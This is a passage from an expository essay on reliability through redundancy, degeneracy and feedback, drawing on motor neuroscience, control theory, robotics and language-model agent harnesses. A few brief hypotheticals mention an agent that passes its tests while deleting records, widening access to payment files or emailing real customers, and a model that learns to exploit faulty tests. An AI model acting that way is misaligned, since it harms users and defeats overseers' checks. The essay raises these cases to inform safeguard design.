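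Tieman and Markou then selected the most diverse groups of five models and compared them with other groups of equal ability. Under majority vote, the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for the other groups, and 72.4 right answers, compared with 71.6. Diversity therefore removed about one wrong answer in ten. Some of those became cases where no three models agreed, which is still an improvement for a user who can send such cases to a person. Differences in what the responses meant were a weaker guide than differences in how the models put them together. Tieman and Markou suspect that the gains were modest partly because the available models are so similar, perhaps because of similar training data and methods. They tested single answers to benchmark questions, so it remains open whether the result holds for agents that pass work to one another.

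Choosing models from different families is a common rule of thumb, but it reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how often pairs drawn from 15 open models both accepted the same false claim, using simple classifiers called probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing across families cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, joint acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

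Their formula explains why. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *r*, then both accept the same false claim with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose both error rates are 20%. Reducing *r* from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the probability that both models are wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Leaving *r* at 0.36 and halving both error rates lowers it to 4.2%. Choosing a second model that is more different but less accurate can therefore easily raise this probability.

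Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They showed each model a claim and its opposite, for example that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if two models both do so, they share an error. This is a little like subtracting the signals of neurons with opposite preferences, because comparing the two answers reveals a general tendency to say yes. But a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is still consistent, so the method can't distinguish two models that both do this from two models that are right.

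Another option is to examine the agents' reasoning instead of counting their answers. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) arranged the reasoning of several agents in a tree, found the points where the arguments diverged, and had another model judge which branch had better support. With small models, this beat majority voting by about 3 percentage points on average. On a set of school mathematics problems, it chose the right answer in 65% of the cases where the majority was wrong and a minority was right. The method works only if at least one agent finds the right answer and the judge does not make the same mistake as the majority.

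## Many ways to do the same task

Redundancy can also mean having more than one way to do a job. Someone reaching for a cup can bend the elbow a little more and the shoulder a little less, or lean forward from the hips, and the hand still gets there. Many researchers now think this freedom is one reason movement is so reliable, though for a long time most saw it mainly as a difficulty for the brain.

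### Bernstein's problem

From the 1930s on, the Soviet physiologist Nikolai Bernstein published analyses of the forces behind filmed movements. He drew attention to the body's surplus of joints and muscles. A common computer model of the arm and forearm has 50 muscles but only 7 degrees of freedom (independent ways for the joints to move), so countless patterns of muscle activity can produce the same reach. Bernstein's problem is how the nervous system ends up with one of them.

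*Learning to Use Muscles* (Loeb, 2021) argues that part of the problem may come from describing tasks too loosely. A standing typist could move a fingertip to the next key with almost any joint from the knuckles down to the feet, but an expert typing ten characters a second uses mostly the knuckles, because they are fast and accurate. The description "move the finger to the next key" leaves out speed and accuracy, so it makes the choice look more open than it is. The choice also narrows as the task gets harder. The seven muscles of the index finger can produce a gentle push in many ways, but these alternatives gradually disappear as the push approaches full strength. Anyone who relies on having spare ways to do a task should therefore check how many remain under heavy load.

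One popular answer to Bernstein's problem is that the nervous system controls muscles in a few fixed groups, called synergies, which leaves it fewer things to decide. Bernstein thought locking the spare degrees of freedom was a beginner's method, which people drop as they gain skill. Loeb compares the search for synergies to analysing a piano from a recording of one piece. The analysis would find a few recurring patterns of keys, although the pianist can play all 88 separately. In one study of five wrist muscles, three synergies accounted for about 90% of the variation in muscle activity, but forces reconstructed from those three had directional errors of over 30%. The error fell below 10% only with five synergies, as many as there were muscles.

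Latash (2012), in *Movements that are Both Variable and Optimal*, treats the surplus of ways to do a task as "abundance". If several combinations of joint angles keep a cup level, a person can choose one that also does something else, such as pushing a door open with an elbow. The joint angles vary from one attempt to the next, but they vary together in ways that keep the cup level.

### Different parts, same result

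This is an example of what biologists call degeneracy, the ability of structurally different components or configurations to produce the same result. The word has no negative meaning here. In 2001 Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally collected examples at every level of biology, and *Multistability and metastability* summarises their range, from the genetic code to the many ways people can convey the same message.

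*Network, degeneracy and bow tie* uses boats to explain how degeneracy differs from ordinary engineering redundancy. A second identical engine makes a boat redundant, while degeneracy means having different ways to move, such as sails and oars. Bad fuel can stop both engines at once, but it won't affect the oars. Degeneracy therefore partly addresses the correlated errors that limit voting among copies, but it offers no protection when the different means share a hidden weakness, as different language models often do.

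The best-known example in neuroscience is a small circuit in crabs and lobsters that drives the pyloric rhythm, a repeating sequence of contractions in the stomach. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder reported that computer models of this circuit with very different settings produced similar rhythms. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* shows two such models, which differ in their ion channels and in the strength of their synapses but fire in the same pattern. Recordings from real animals also show different circuits producing the same rhythm. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, a 2026 simulation study, assembled a set of model circuits with closely matched rhythms. Across that set, seven of the 15 settings still spanned more than 94% of the range the simulation allowed.

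The settings still matter, because settings that vary widely one at a time may still have to match each other closely. For example, if two numbers between 0 and 10 have to add up to 10, each can take any value in the range, but a pair picked at random will almost never work. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* also reports that the circuit tolerates changes in the connections between neurons better than changes in the neurons' own channels.

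Circuits that behave alike in normal conditions can behave differently under stress. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* describes this as "cryptic" variability that a disturbance can expose. Engineered systems can have the same problem. Two systems may pass the same acceptance test in different ways, and the test will not show which one fails when conditions change.

### Correcting only what matters

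Degeneracy explains why many solutions exist, but not how a controller should use them. Todorov and Jordan proposed an answer based on optimal feedback control in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement* (2002). In their theory, the brain uses a rule that turns the body's current state into the next command, rather than planning an exact path and forcing the arm to follow it. The rule is chosen to minimise the expected cost of the whole movement. From this they derived the minimal intervention principle, under which the controller corrects a deviation only if it interferes with the task.

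A small example shows how this works. Two fingers press on a scale, and their forces have to add up to 10 newtons. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the commands to the fingers, and let the cost be

(total force − 10)² + 0.1(*u*₁² + *u*₂²),

where the second term stands for effort. Without any errors, the best command is 4.76 for each finger. The total is then 9.52, a little short of 10, because closing the gap would cost more in effort than it saves in error. Now suppose that the fingers' forces are off by *e*₁ and *e*₂ and that the controller can see this. Minimising the cost again shows that each finger's command should change by −(*e*₁ + *e*₂)/2.1.

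| Error in finger 1 | Error in finger 2 | Correction to each finger | Total before correction | Total after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 9.52 | 9.52 |
| +1 | +1 | −0.95 | 11.52 | 9.62 |
| +1 | 0 | −0.48 | 10.52 | 9.57 |

Errors of +1 and −1 cancel, so the controller does not correct them. A controller that corrected each finger to 4.76 newtons would change the commands to 3.76 and 5.76. The total would not improve, and the effort cost would rise by 0.2. Muscle noise would also increase, because the finger pressing harder would add more noise than the other removed. In the last row, finger 2 helps correct finger 1's error. Coordination between the fingers thus follows from the cost, without a fixed synergy linking them.

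Over many attempts, this makes the total force vary much less than the force of each finger. If the errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 newton in each finger, correction reduces the standard deviation to about 0.71 newtons for each finger and 0.07 for the total. Someone who measured only one finger would think the control was poor. When people hold a laser pistol on a target, their joints likewise vary mostly in combinations that leave the aim unchanged.

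Todorov and Jordan showed that the principle holds far beyond such simple cases. They define *V* as the expected cost still to come if the controller acts as well as possible from now on. For a broad class of systems, the best command is

*u* = −*Z*⁻¹*B*ᵀ∇*V*,

where *B* describes how commands move the body, *Z* combines the penalties for effort and noise, and ∇*V* is the slope of the remaining cost. The controller pushes the body downhill on *V*, and if a deviation leaves *V* unchanged there is nothing to correct. A lucky deviation that lowers the remaining cost even gets a further push in the same direction.

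They also simulated two points that started 20 centimetres apart and had to stop at the same place, which could be anywhere. Feedback arrived 50 milliseconds late. The points always stopped close together, but the meeting place varied a good deal from run to run. When the task was to pass through a series of targets, the paths varied least at the targets.

On this account, a controller held to one planned path does worse because it must minimise its deviation from the plan at every moment as well as the original cost. Todorov and Jordan proved that giving more weight to such added terms raises the expected cost of the original task, or at best leaves it unchanged.

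Evidence from people only partly supports this. *Task-dependent responses to muscle vibration during reaching* compares good control to steering a boat, where a gust needs a firm correction in a narrow channel but hardly any on the open sea, and cites experiments with mechanical pushes as direct support. Loeb describes a case in which a push bends the wrist and a reflex from the wrist muscles acts on the elbow. When people turn the forearm over, the reflex reverses, so it helps bring the hand back in both postures.

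But Rácz and Valero-Cuevas (2013) studied people holding an object still with three fingers and found signs of control even over combinations of forces that did not affect the grip (*Spatio-temporal analysis reveals active control of both task-relevant and task-irrelevant variables*). Osu, Morishige and colleagues (2015) had people practise reaching through several points in turn (*Practice reduces task relevant variance modulation and forms nominal trajectory*). With practice, the hand settled into a stereotyped path, which looks more like following a plan.

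The pattern of variation alone also doesn't show that someone is correcting errors selectively. In *Stochastic optimal open-loop control as a theory of force and impedance planning*, a simulated arm pointed at a line without using sensory feedback. It tensed opposing muscles to stiffen itself, and its end points still varied more along the line, where variation was harmless, than across it. To test for selective correction, an experimenter has to disturb the movement and observe the response.

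### Habits that are good enough

Loeb accepts that people often perform close to the optimum, but doubts that the brain computes it. To do so, the brain would need a model of the body that included the circuits of the spinal cord as well as the muscles and bones. He thinks people learn by trial and error from infancy, store the solutions that work well enough, and adapt them to new tasks. An apparent fixed synergy or optimal plan may be a motor habit.

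In *Muscle Coordination Is Habitual Rather than Optimal*, de Rugy, Loeb and Carroll found evidence for habits. They recorded the electrical activity of five wrist muscles and fed it into a computer model of the wrist that moved a cursor. This let them disable a muscle in the model while leaving the real one intact. A controller that limits effort should stop using a muscle that no longer moves the cursor. The six volunteers instead used it 2.87 times as much as before, and their use of it had not fallen after 768 trials, or about an hour and a half. They hit the targets by aiming for a different wrist force, which they produced with their usual combination of muscles.

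The volunteers also kept using a muscle that the model had made unusually noisy. In another version, de Rugy and colleagues temporarily weakened a real wrist muscle, reducing its force by 15% to 72%. People responded by increasing the same pattern of muscle activity.

Habits do change, however, and an hour and a half is short compared with a lifetime of using one's wrists. Loeb describes a monkey that made several hundred rapid elbow movements a day. For the first week it used three elbow muscles in much the same way, then gradually shifted the work towards the muscles that could do it with less effort. Optimal control may therefore describe the result of long practice fairly well, while habits explain what people do in the meantime. The distinction matters most just after the body changes, when the old habit still works but is no longer the best solution.

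Simulations suggest that habits might be enough because many different solutions work, so a search does not need to find the best one. Loeb and his colleagues built a model arm with six muscles and a spinal cord that had 438 adjustable settings. Trial and error from random starting values always found settings that produced good reaches, and different starting values led to very different settings.

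How the model learned also affected whether its solutions could be combined. When it learned a second reach by modifying its settings for the first, a blend of the two solutions worked for targets in between. Blending was unreliable when it learned the second reach from scratch, even if both solutions were good on their own.

### Robots with more connections

In *A Biologically Inspired Design Principle for Building Robust Robotic Systems*, Li, Zenkri and colleagues (2024) at the Technical University of Berlin try to turn biological robustness into a design rule. Software engineers usually divide a system into modules that exchange information through simple interfaces. Li and colleagues argue that robots need richer links, in which each part adjusts what it sends according to the current state of the others. They drew mostly on examples from outside motor control, such as the tadpole's ability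 to learn to use an eye grafted onto its tail.

The researchers tested the idea on a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle whose sliding and turning parts lock one another. The basic robot solved a four-part lockbox in 3 of 10 attempts. They then linked its vision and movement more closely, so that it moved its camera to get a better look at each handle before grasping it, and it succeeded in 9 of 10. Adding links to the planning software raised this to 10 of 10. The full system also worked from different starting positions and with up to two of its fingers disabled.

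The jump from three successes to nine is too large to be luck, but the one from nine to ten could easily be chance. One of the later links, which let the robot reuse movements that had worked before, made no clear difference. Nearly all the benefit came from the robot seeing the handles better, and a more accurate vision module with an ordinary interface might have achieved the same. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't yet establish a general rule, because Li and colleagues designed every link by hand for this one puzzle.

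The same laboratory has since developed a method called AICON (for Active InterCONnect). In *Behavior Generation for the Real World*, Mengers, Pfisterer and colleagues (2026) explain it with a robot that has to put a cube in a drawer. The robot keeps running estimates, including the cube's position, how far the drawer is open and the probability that it is holding the cube. Equations link these estimates. For instance, one equation represents the fact that a cube in the hand moves with the hand. The robot uses the equations to calculate how much a small movement would help along every chain that leads from its motors to the goal. It then follows the chain with the largest effect.

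Nobody programs the order of the steps. While the drawer is closed, moving the cube cannot help, so the strongest chain runs through the drawer handle and the robot opens the drawer. It then reaches for the cube, because carrying only becomes useful once it is probably holding something. If the cube slips, the estimated probability of a grasp falls, so reaching becomes the most useful action again and the robot picks the cube back up. A fixed list of steps would need a separate instruction for a dropped cube.

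AICON also uses spare degrees of freedom much as people seem to. When two goals conflict, the robot pursues the less urgent one only in directions that do not harm the more urgent one. On a real pushing task, the robot succeeded 98% of the time when the software resolved such conflicts at the first quantity that both goals affected. Success fell to 12% when the software could resolve them only at the robot's joints, where the spare freedom is not described in terms of the task.

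Mengers and colleagues see a direct parallel with human motor control, but they developed AICON for robots and noticed many of the similarities afterwards. The parallel is therefore better evidence that controlling a robot and controlling a body are similar problems than that copying the body helped. AICON also fails when looking one step ahead is not enough. It cannot solve the Towers of Hanoi, which MAKER solved, because a player sometimes has to move a disk away from its goal. It has the same trouble with irreversible actions whose consequences appear later.

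### Checking results instead of steps

An engineer who builds a software agent also has to choose whether the harness prescribes each step or lets the agent find its own way and checks the result. Suppose an agent has to fix a program that calculates invoices wrongly. On one run it changes the function that computes tax, and on another the function that reads the tax rates. If both versions produce correct invoices, a harness that follows the minimum intervention principle accepts both. If a test fails, the harness sends the agent the details and lets it try again.

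A harness that required one sequence of actions would reject much harmless variation, such as the changes in action order that Rabanser and colleagues observed. A prescribed sequence can also fail when a file has moved or a tool has changed, just as a planned arm movement can fail when someone moves the cup.

Todorov and Jordan's proof doesn't settle the matter for software, because it compares controllers that are each optimal for their own cost function. A language model is not optimal, and an agent without a good strategy may do better when given one. MAKER, for example, supplied a strategy in its prompt. Stored routines can also be useful, as they are for Loeb's learners. An agent that does the same job every day may well do it more cheaply from a saved procedure, provided something alerts it when the procedure no longer fits.

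Checking results also works only when someone can tell whether a result is right. An invoice has a known correct total, but the right answer for a legal opinion often isn't known, so a reviewer may have to rely partly on whether the writer consulted the right statutes and read the relevant cases. In such cases, prescribed steps substitute for a test of the outcome.

### Dimensions that nobody measures

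Leaving irrelevant dimensions free is safe only if someone knows which ones are irrelevant. In the finger example, the cost function includes only the total force and the effort of the commands. If the fingers were pressing on a glass plate that cracks under uneven pressure, errors of +1 and −1 would matter a great deal, but the controller would still not correct them.

Ignored errors can also accumulate. Suppose the errors persist, and each step adds a random change with a standard deviation of 0.1 newtons to each finger's error. After 100 steps, the difference between the two forces has a standard deviation of 1.4 newtons, and after 2,500 steps about 7. Meanwhile, the total has drifted by only about 0.3 newtons, so a monitor that tracked only the total would miss the problem.

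For a software agent, the unmeasured dimensions include every side effect that the tests do not cover. The agent that repairs the invoice program might pass every test but also delete old records, give all employees access to the payment files or send trial invoices to real customers. A harness that checks only whether the invoices are correct cannot distinguish these changes from harmless variation. More of them can accumulate the longer the agent works.

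Bodies have some protection against this. Muscles tire and joints reach their limits, so a movement that drifts too far from normal soon becomes difficult, even if it achieves its goal. People also pursue other goals at the same time, such as staying upright and avoiding pain. This may be one reason Rácz and Valero-Cuevas found that people controlled forces that did not matter to the grip. A computer puts no comparable limits on an agent, which can delete a customer database with no more effort than a temporary file.

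Robots have a version of the same problem. Mengers and colleagues warn that AICON can use only the relationships its designers put in, and that leaving one out makes the robot behave worse without producing an error message. The cause can be hard to trace.

Engineers can reduce the danger by limiting what the agent can change. They can let it work on a copy of the system, then compare the copy with the original to check everything that changed instead of only the invoices. If the rules for that comparison list forbidden changes, any harmful change that nobody thought of will pass. If they list permitted changes, an unexpected change counts as an error until someone has looked at it. The second approach is safer but gives up some of the benefit of having many solutions, because it also blocks good repairs that nobody foresaw.

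A copy does not help with actions that reach outside it, such as sending an email or paying a supplier. There is good reason for the harness to control these steps directly, because the email or payment has already gone out by the time anyone can check the result.

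## Feedback, delay and correction

A harness that tests an agent's work and sends back the failures uses feedback. A system runs in open loop if it acts without measuring the results, like a toaster on a timer. It runs in closed loop if it measures the results and uses them to correct its next action, like an oven with a thermostat. A closed loop can get accurate results from inaccurate parts and, unlike voting, can remove errors that the parts make every time. It can also make the results worse, especially when the corrections come late.

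### Accurate results from inaccurate parts

The standard example is an amplifier that Harold Black invented in the 1920s. Suppose an engineer wants to amplify a signal 100 times, but the gain of the available components can be off by 50%. An open-loop amplifier could multiply the signal by 50 to 150. Texas A&M's *Characteristics of Feedback Control Systems I* works through Black's alternative. The engineer uses equally poor components to build an amplifier with a much higher nominal gain, *A* = 10,000, and subtracts a fraction *β* = 0.01 of the output from the input. The whole circuit multiplies the signal by *A*/(1 + *βA*), which is 99.0. If *A* drops to 5,000, the result is 98.0, and if it rises to 15,000, the result is 99.3.

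Feedback reduces the amplifier's gain by 99%, but it lets the circuit correct even a fault that all the components share, because it compares the output with the input it is supposed to match.

Accuracy now depends on *β*, however. If *β* is 10% too large, the output falls by about 9%, and a stronger amplifier won't help. Black's design works because a fraction is much easier to fix precisely than an amplifier's strength. For a software agent, the counterpart of *β* is whatever tells the agent how far it is from the goal, such as a set of tests. An agent with faulty tests will keep correcting its work until the work has the same fault. (A model can also learn to exploit such faults, which is a matter for a later section.)

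*Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2019) lists two drawbacks of feedback: it may cause instability, and it feeds measurement noise into the system. Noise is the simpler problem. Suppose a controller corrects a fraction *g* of the measured error at each step, and each measurement is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre. If *g* is 1, the controller responds fully to every false reading, and the position is as noisy as the measurements. If *g* is 0.2, the scatter falls to √(*g*/(2 − *g*)), or 0.33 millimetres, but the controller needs about ten steps to remove nine-tenths of a real deviation.

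### What delay does

Instability comes mostly from delay. *Dysmetria and Errors in Predictions* describes a controller that guides a hand to a target using delayed signals. When the hand arrives, the latest signal still shows it short of the target, so the controller keeps pushing and the hand overshoots. The controller then pulls it back too far for the same reason. Nerve delays alone range from about 10 milliseconds in a shrew to 100 in an elephant.

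To see how much delay a loop can tolerate, let *x*ₙ be the error at step *n*, and let the controller subtract a fraction *g* of the error from *k* steps earlier:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *x*ₙ − *g* *x*ₙ₋ₖ.

The fraction *g* is the gain. Without delay, each step multiplies the error by 1 − *g*, so the error dies away for any gain between 0 and 2. (Between 1 and 2 the controller overshoots every time, but by less and less.) With delay, the gain has to be below

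2 cos(*kπ*/(2*k* + 1)),

a result that Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, credits to Levin and May and to Kuruklis. The limit is 2 without delay, 1 with one step of delay, about 0.62 with two and about 0.15 with ten. At exactly 1 with one step of delay, an error of 10 goes through 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0 and then repeats forever.

A gain of 0.8 can therefore be excellent or disastrous. The table follows an error that starts at 10, with no earlier errors still in the loop:

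| Delay | Start | Step 2 | Step 4 | Step 6 | Step 8 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One step | 10 | 2.0 | −7.6 | 3.3 | 2.9 | −3.8 |
| Two steps | 10 | 10.0 | −6.0 | −15.6 | 0.4 | 21.5 |

For long delays, the limit on the gain is close to *π*/2 divided by the delay in steps, so doubling the delay roughly halves the limit.

Some tasks also have a minimum gain. A standing person, like a broom balanced on a hand, falls over if the corrections are too weak. *Anticipatory coadaptation of ankle stiffness and sensorimotor gain for standing balance* calculates the range of gains that keeps a person upright for a given delay. Stiffening the ankles lowers the whole range, so a gain that was safe with relaxed ankles may become too strong when the person tenses up.

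### A fish that stays within the limit

In *Logarithmic coding leads to adaptive stabilization in the presence of sensorimotor delays*, Demarchi, Coraggioso and colleagues (2025) observed the effects of delay in *Danionella cerebrum*, a tiny transparent fish. They held two-week-old fish by the head in gel and projected a moving pattern beneath them, as if a current were carrying them along. The fish swam to hold their position, and a computer moved the pattern according to their tail beats.

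The fish matched the current on average, but their speed kept rising and falling about 1.5 times a second. The total feedback delay was about 150 milliseconds, including 60 from the equipment. An animal that keeps making the same correction for 150 milliseconds after passing the right speed should complete a full cycle in roughly four times that delay, or 0.6 seconds, which is close to the observed 0.67 seconds.

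In Demarchi and colleagues' basic model, the outcome depends on one number, *μ*, which is the product of the delay, the fish's responsiveness to drift and the visual effect of swimming. Below about 0.37, the speed settles smoothly. Between 0.37 and 1.57 (*π*/2 again), it swings before settling, and above 1.57 the swings grow. Swimming has a larger visual effect when the bottom is close, and a fish can't directly sense how far away the bottom is. If its responsiveness were fixed, *μ* would rise in proportion to the visual effect. But when the researchers changed that effect, *μ* barely moved and mostly stayed in the middle range, where the fish correct quickly without losing control.

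This happens because the fish change their speed by a percentage. If swimming has twice the visual effect, the fish need only half the speed to cancel the current. A given percentage of that speed is also half as large, so the response shrinks by the right amount. The fish also respond less per unit of drift when the drift is large, which stops big swings from growing. Neither rule requires the fish to predict anything or to know the distance.

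### How the arm responds to a push

When something pushes a person's arm, the muscles respond in three overlapping waves, which Kurtzer (2015), in *Long-latency reflexes account for limb biomechanics through several supraspinal pathways*, reviews:

| Response | Time after the push | Main route | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal | 20–45 ms | Spinal cord | Stretch of the responding muscle |
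| Long-latency | 50–100 ms | Spinal cord, brainstem and motor cortex | Forces that act across several joints |
| Voluntary | From 100 ms | Many brain areas | Almost anything the person chooses |

The spinal response takes the shortest route, and it makes a muscle contract only if the push has stretched that muscle. This isn't always useful, because a force applied at the elbow also moves the shoulder. Kurtzer describes experiments in which a robot pushed on either the shoulder or the elbow, moving the shoulder by the same amount in both cases. The spinal response in a shoulder muscle was identical, but the long-latency response was larger when the push acted on the shoulder itself. The researchers then combined pushes so that only the elbow moved. The shoulder muscle kept its length and gave no spinal response, but within 100 milliseconds it responded correctly to the force on the shoulder.

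Twisting the forearm stretches the biceps, a muscle that both turns the forearm and bends the elbow. If the biceps alone responded, it would counter the twist but also bend the elbow. The long-latency response therefore activates the biceps and relaxes the brachialis, a neighbouring muscle that only bends the elbow.

The long-latency response also depends on a person's intentions. It is larger when people try to resist a push than when they try to give way, although giving way does not eliminate it. *Primary motor cortex and fast feedback responses to mechanical perturbations* cites evidence that the response also depends on the goals of the task and on decisions in progress. Voluntary responses are even more flexible, since a person can suppress them entirely or respond to a tap on the foot by flicking a finger.

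Each of these abilities takes time. A hand moving at one metre per second travels 2 centimetres before the earliest spinal response, 5 before the long-latency response and 10 before a voluntary one. In *Priors Engaged in Long-Latency Responses to Mechanical Perturbations Suggest a Rapid Update in State Estimation*, a simulated controller that ignored a delay of 60 milliseconds, shorter than that of a voluntary response, could make smooth reaches but became unstable when something pushed the joint. Relying less on sensory feedback restored its stability, but its corrections were then slower than those of real people. Slower correction is therefore only a partial remedy. The next section covers the other remedy, predicting the sensory signals before they arrive.

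### When an agent controls a number

The arithmetic of delay applies directly to AI agents that adjust numerical quantities. Suppose an agent compares the number of web servers a company has with the number it needs every five minutes, then orders or shuts down enough to correct 80% of the difference. If each change takes effect by the next check, a shortage of 10 servers falls to 2 and then almost to zero. If changes take 15 minutes, the bottom row of the table applies. The agent keeps ordering servers for a shortage that its earlier orders will cover. After 30 minutes it has about 16 too many, and after 50 minutes about 22 too few.

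To prevent this, the agent needs to order less each time, track what is already on the way, or wait 15 minutes between checks so that it sees the result of each order before placing the next. Reading the current figures more intelligently would not help, because the agent already reads them correctly.

Changing strategy too often can cause a similar problem. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, analyse agents that switch between ways of controlling a physical system. Each way may be stable by itself, but every switch can give the system a jolt that needs time to die down. The average time between switches has to be longer than

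ln *ν* / (*γ* − *βτ*),

where *ν* is the largest factor by which a switch can increase their measure of error, *γ* is the rate at which errors die down and *βτ* is the part of that rate lost to delay. (This *β* has nothing to do with Black's.) The delay *τ* is a total, to which reasoning, looking up information and calling tools all contribute. In their example the minimum was 1.30 seconds without delay, and the simulated system became unstable at about 1.2. If delay used up half of *γ*, the minimum would double to 2.6 seconds.

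Eslami and Yu support this with simulations of very small systems, and acknowledge that the quantities in the formula may be hard to estimate for a language model. Du and Chan (2026) survey the wider field in *Large Language Models in the Loop* and describe the widespread lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem. They treat a model's response time as a delay, a failed call as a lost message, and a false answer as a disturbance of limited size. The last assumption suits some tasks much better than others.

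### Language models as unreliable modules

Most agents work with text and code, where the error is rarely a single number. In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) nevertheless propose cybernetics as the missing science of such agents. They regard language models as unreliable modules of the kind that Qian Xuesen wanted engineers to build into reliable systems. They draw design principles from six ideas in cybernetics, including feedback, limits on information and the study of systems as black boxes.

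Wang and colleagues' principle of feedback is that each result from a tool must affect what the agent does next. A language model can receive a report of a failed test and then produce the same plan again, which they call feedback blindness. They recommend that after a failed test, the harness should reject any edit until the agent has named the test, the cause and a planned repair. Every 20 to 50 steps, the harness should also restate the original task and list what is finished, unfinished or broken. If the same item stays broken through several of these checks, the agent should rethink the goal or ask a person.

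These suggestions are reasonable, but Wang and colleagues derive them from principles and do not test them experimentally. A model can write a plausible diagnosis and then make the edit it would have made anyway, so engineers would have to measure whether requiring a diagnosis helps.

Another of the six ideas, Ashby's law of requisite variety, is that a controller needs enough different responses to handle the disturbances it faces. If eight different faults can occur and the controller has only two responses, at least four different outcomes remain possible. The law explains why an agent that can only edit text cannot repair a problem in the tools that build the program. But it assumes that no single response produces the same outcome for several faults, and restarting a computer does. An agent with a few broadly effective responses may therefore need fewer responses than the number of possible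 faults suggests.

The limit on information is more directly useful. A test that reports only pass or fail gives at most one bit of information. If a fault is equally likely to be in any of eight modules, an agent needs at least three pass-or-fail results to find it, but only one error message that names the module. More informative messages can therefore improve feedback, as can more frequent tests.

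### The harness as controller

Wang and colleagues treat the language model as the regulator and the results from tools as its feedback. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead treat the harness as the controller and the model as a random component that it governs. They argue that a model sees only the text the harness gives it and remembers nothing between steps unless the harness supplies it again. They conclude that reliability over a long task depends on three properties of the harness.

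*Stability* means that the agent does not, on average, move away from its goal. If *V*(*s*ₜ) is the distance between the state at step *t* and the nearest state that fits the goal, the expected value of *V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) must be no greater than *V*(*s*ₜ). *Context drift* is the change in the text in the model's context. Zhang and colleagues turn that text into numerical representations and measure how far their distribution has moved from the initial one. *Control lag* is the number of steps between the harness detecting a problem and the correction reaching the model.

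These definitions are imperfect measures of reliability. An agent that does nothing counts as stable, because its distance from the goal never grows. An agent that rewrites a bad design may have to break the program first, moving away from the goal before it gets closer. Some drift is also a sign of progress, because a programmer who has read the relevant files has quite different things in mind from one who has just received the task. Zhang and colleagues' practical substitute avoids this last problem by measuring the share of relevant files, tests and constraints still in view.

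Control lag is measured from when the harness detects a problem, so a harness that misses most errors but reports the rest immediately would have no lag. Physiologists time a reflex from the push that triggers it. The equivalent for an agent would be to count from the step where the error occurred, which researchers could do by planting errors at known points.

### One model under two harnesses

There is strong evidence that harnesses matter. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of long programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% under a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4% under Anthropic's Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is almost twice the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models under SEAL. Zhang and colleagues, who take these figures from a leaderboard run by the company Morph, also cite a comparison on a smaller set of tasks in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% under a harness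 built for programming and 34% under a general-purpose one.

Better feedback may not have made the difference. Zhang and colleagues classify the changes from SEAL to Claude Code under execution, tools and context, not verification. Clearer error messages from the tools may have helped, but so may better search or a better choice of what to show the model. In another of their examples, which has even less to do with feedback, the company Vercel reduced an agent's tools from 15 to 2, and the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%.

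Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment of their own, with three models and three harnesses on 100 tasks from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness showed the model everything that had happened so far, including raw error messages. The improved one summarised old steps, offered fewer tools, gave structured error messages and retried failed calls. The full harness added checks on each step, detection of repeated actions, and the ability to return to an earlier state. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over two runs:

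| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Each model came first under one of the harnesses, though sometimes by only half a task. The variance in scores between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. That ratio depends heavily on the researchers' choice of models with almost equal scores on a coding leaderboard and harnesses that ranged from minimal to elaborate. Testing very different models with three similar harnesses could easily reverse the result. Zhang and colleagues limit their thesis to models of comparable ability and don't present the ratio as universal.

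They call the minimal harness open-loop, but its agent still saw the results of its actions and could respond to them. The experiment therefore compares different kinds of feedback, and the harnesses also differ in other ways, such as context length and number of tools, so it cannot isolate the effect of feedback itself. A cleaner experiment would keep one harness, withhold the test results or deliver them several steps late, and measure how the success rate changes.

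The results also count against the claim that recovery from errors depends only on the harness. Replacing the improved harness with the full one added 9 points for GLM-5.1 but only 1.5 for Kimi K2.6. Both models received the same kinds of check, so the benefit must depend partly on how the model uses them.

### Can a model correct itself?

A model can also review its work without any new information. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) tested this on reasoning problems and found that the accuracy of the models of the time usually fell. Some earlier studies had found gains, but they used the right answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which is impossible when nobody knows the answer.

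Simple arithmetic shows how a competent reviewer can do harm. Suppose a review corrects a fraction *f* of wrong answers and spoils a fraction *s* of right ones. Accuracy then changes from *a* to

*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*f*.

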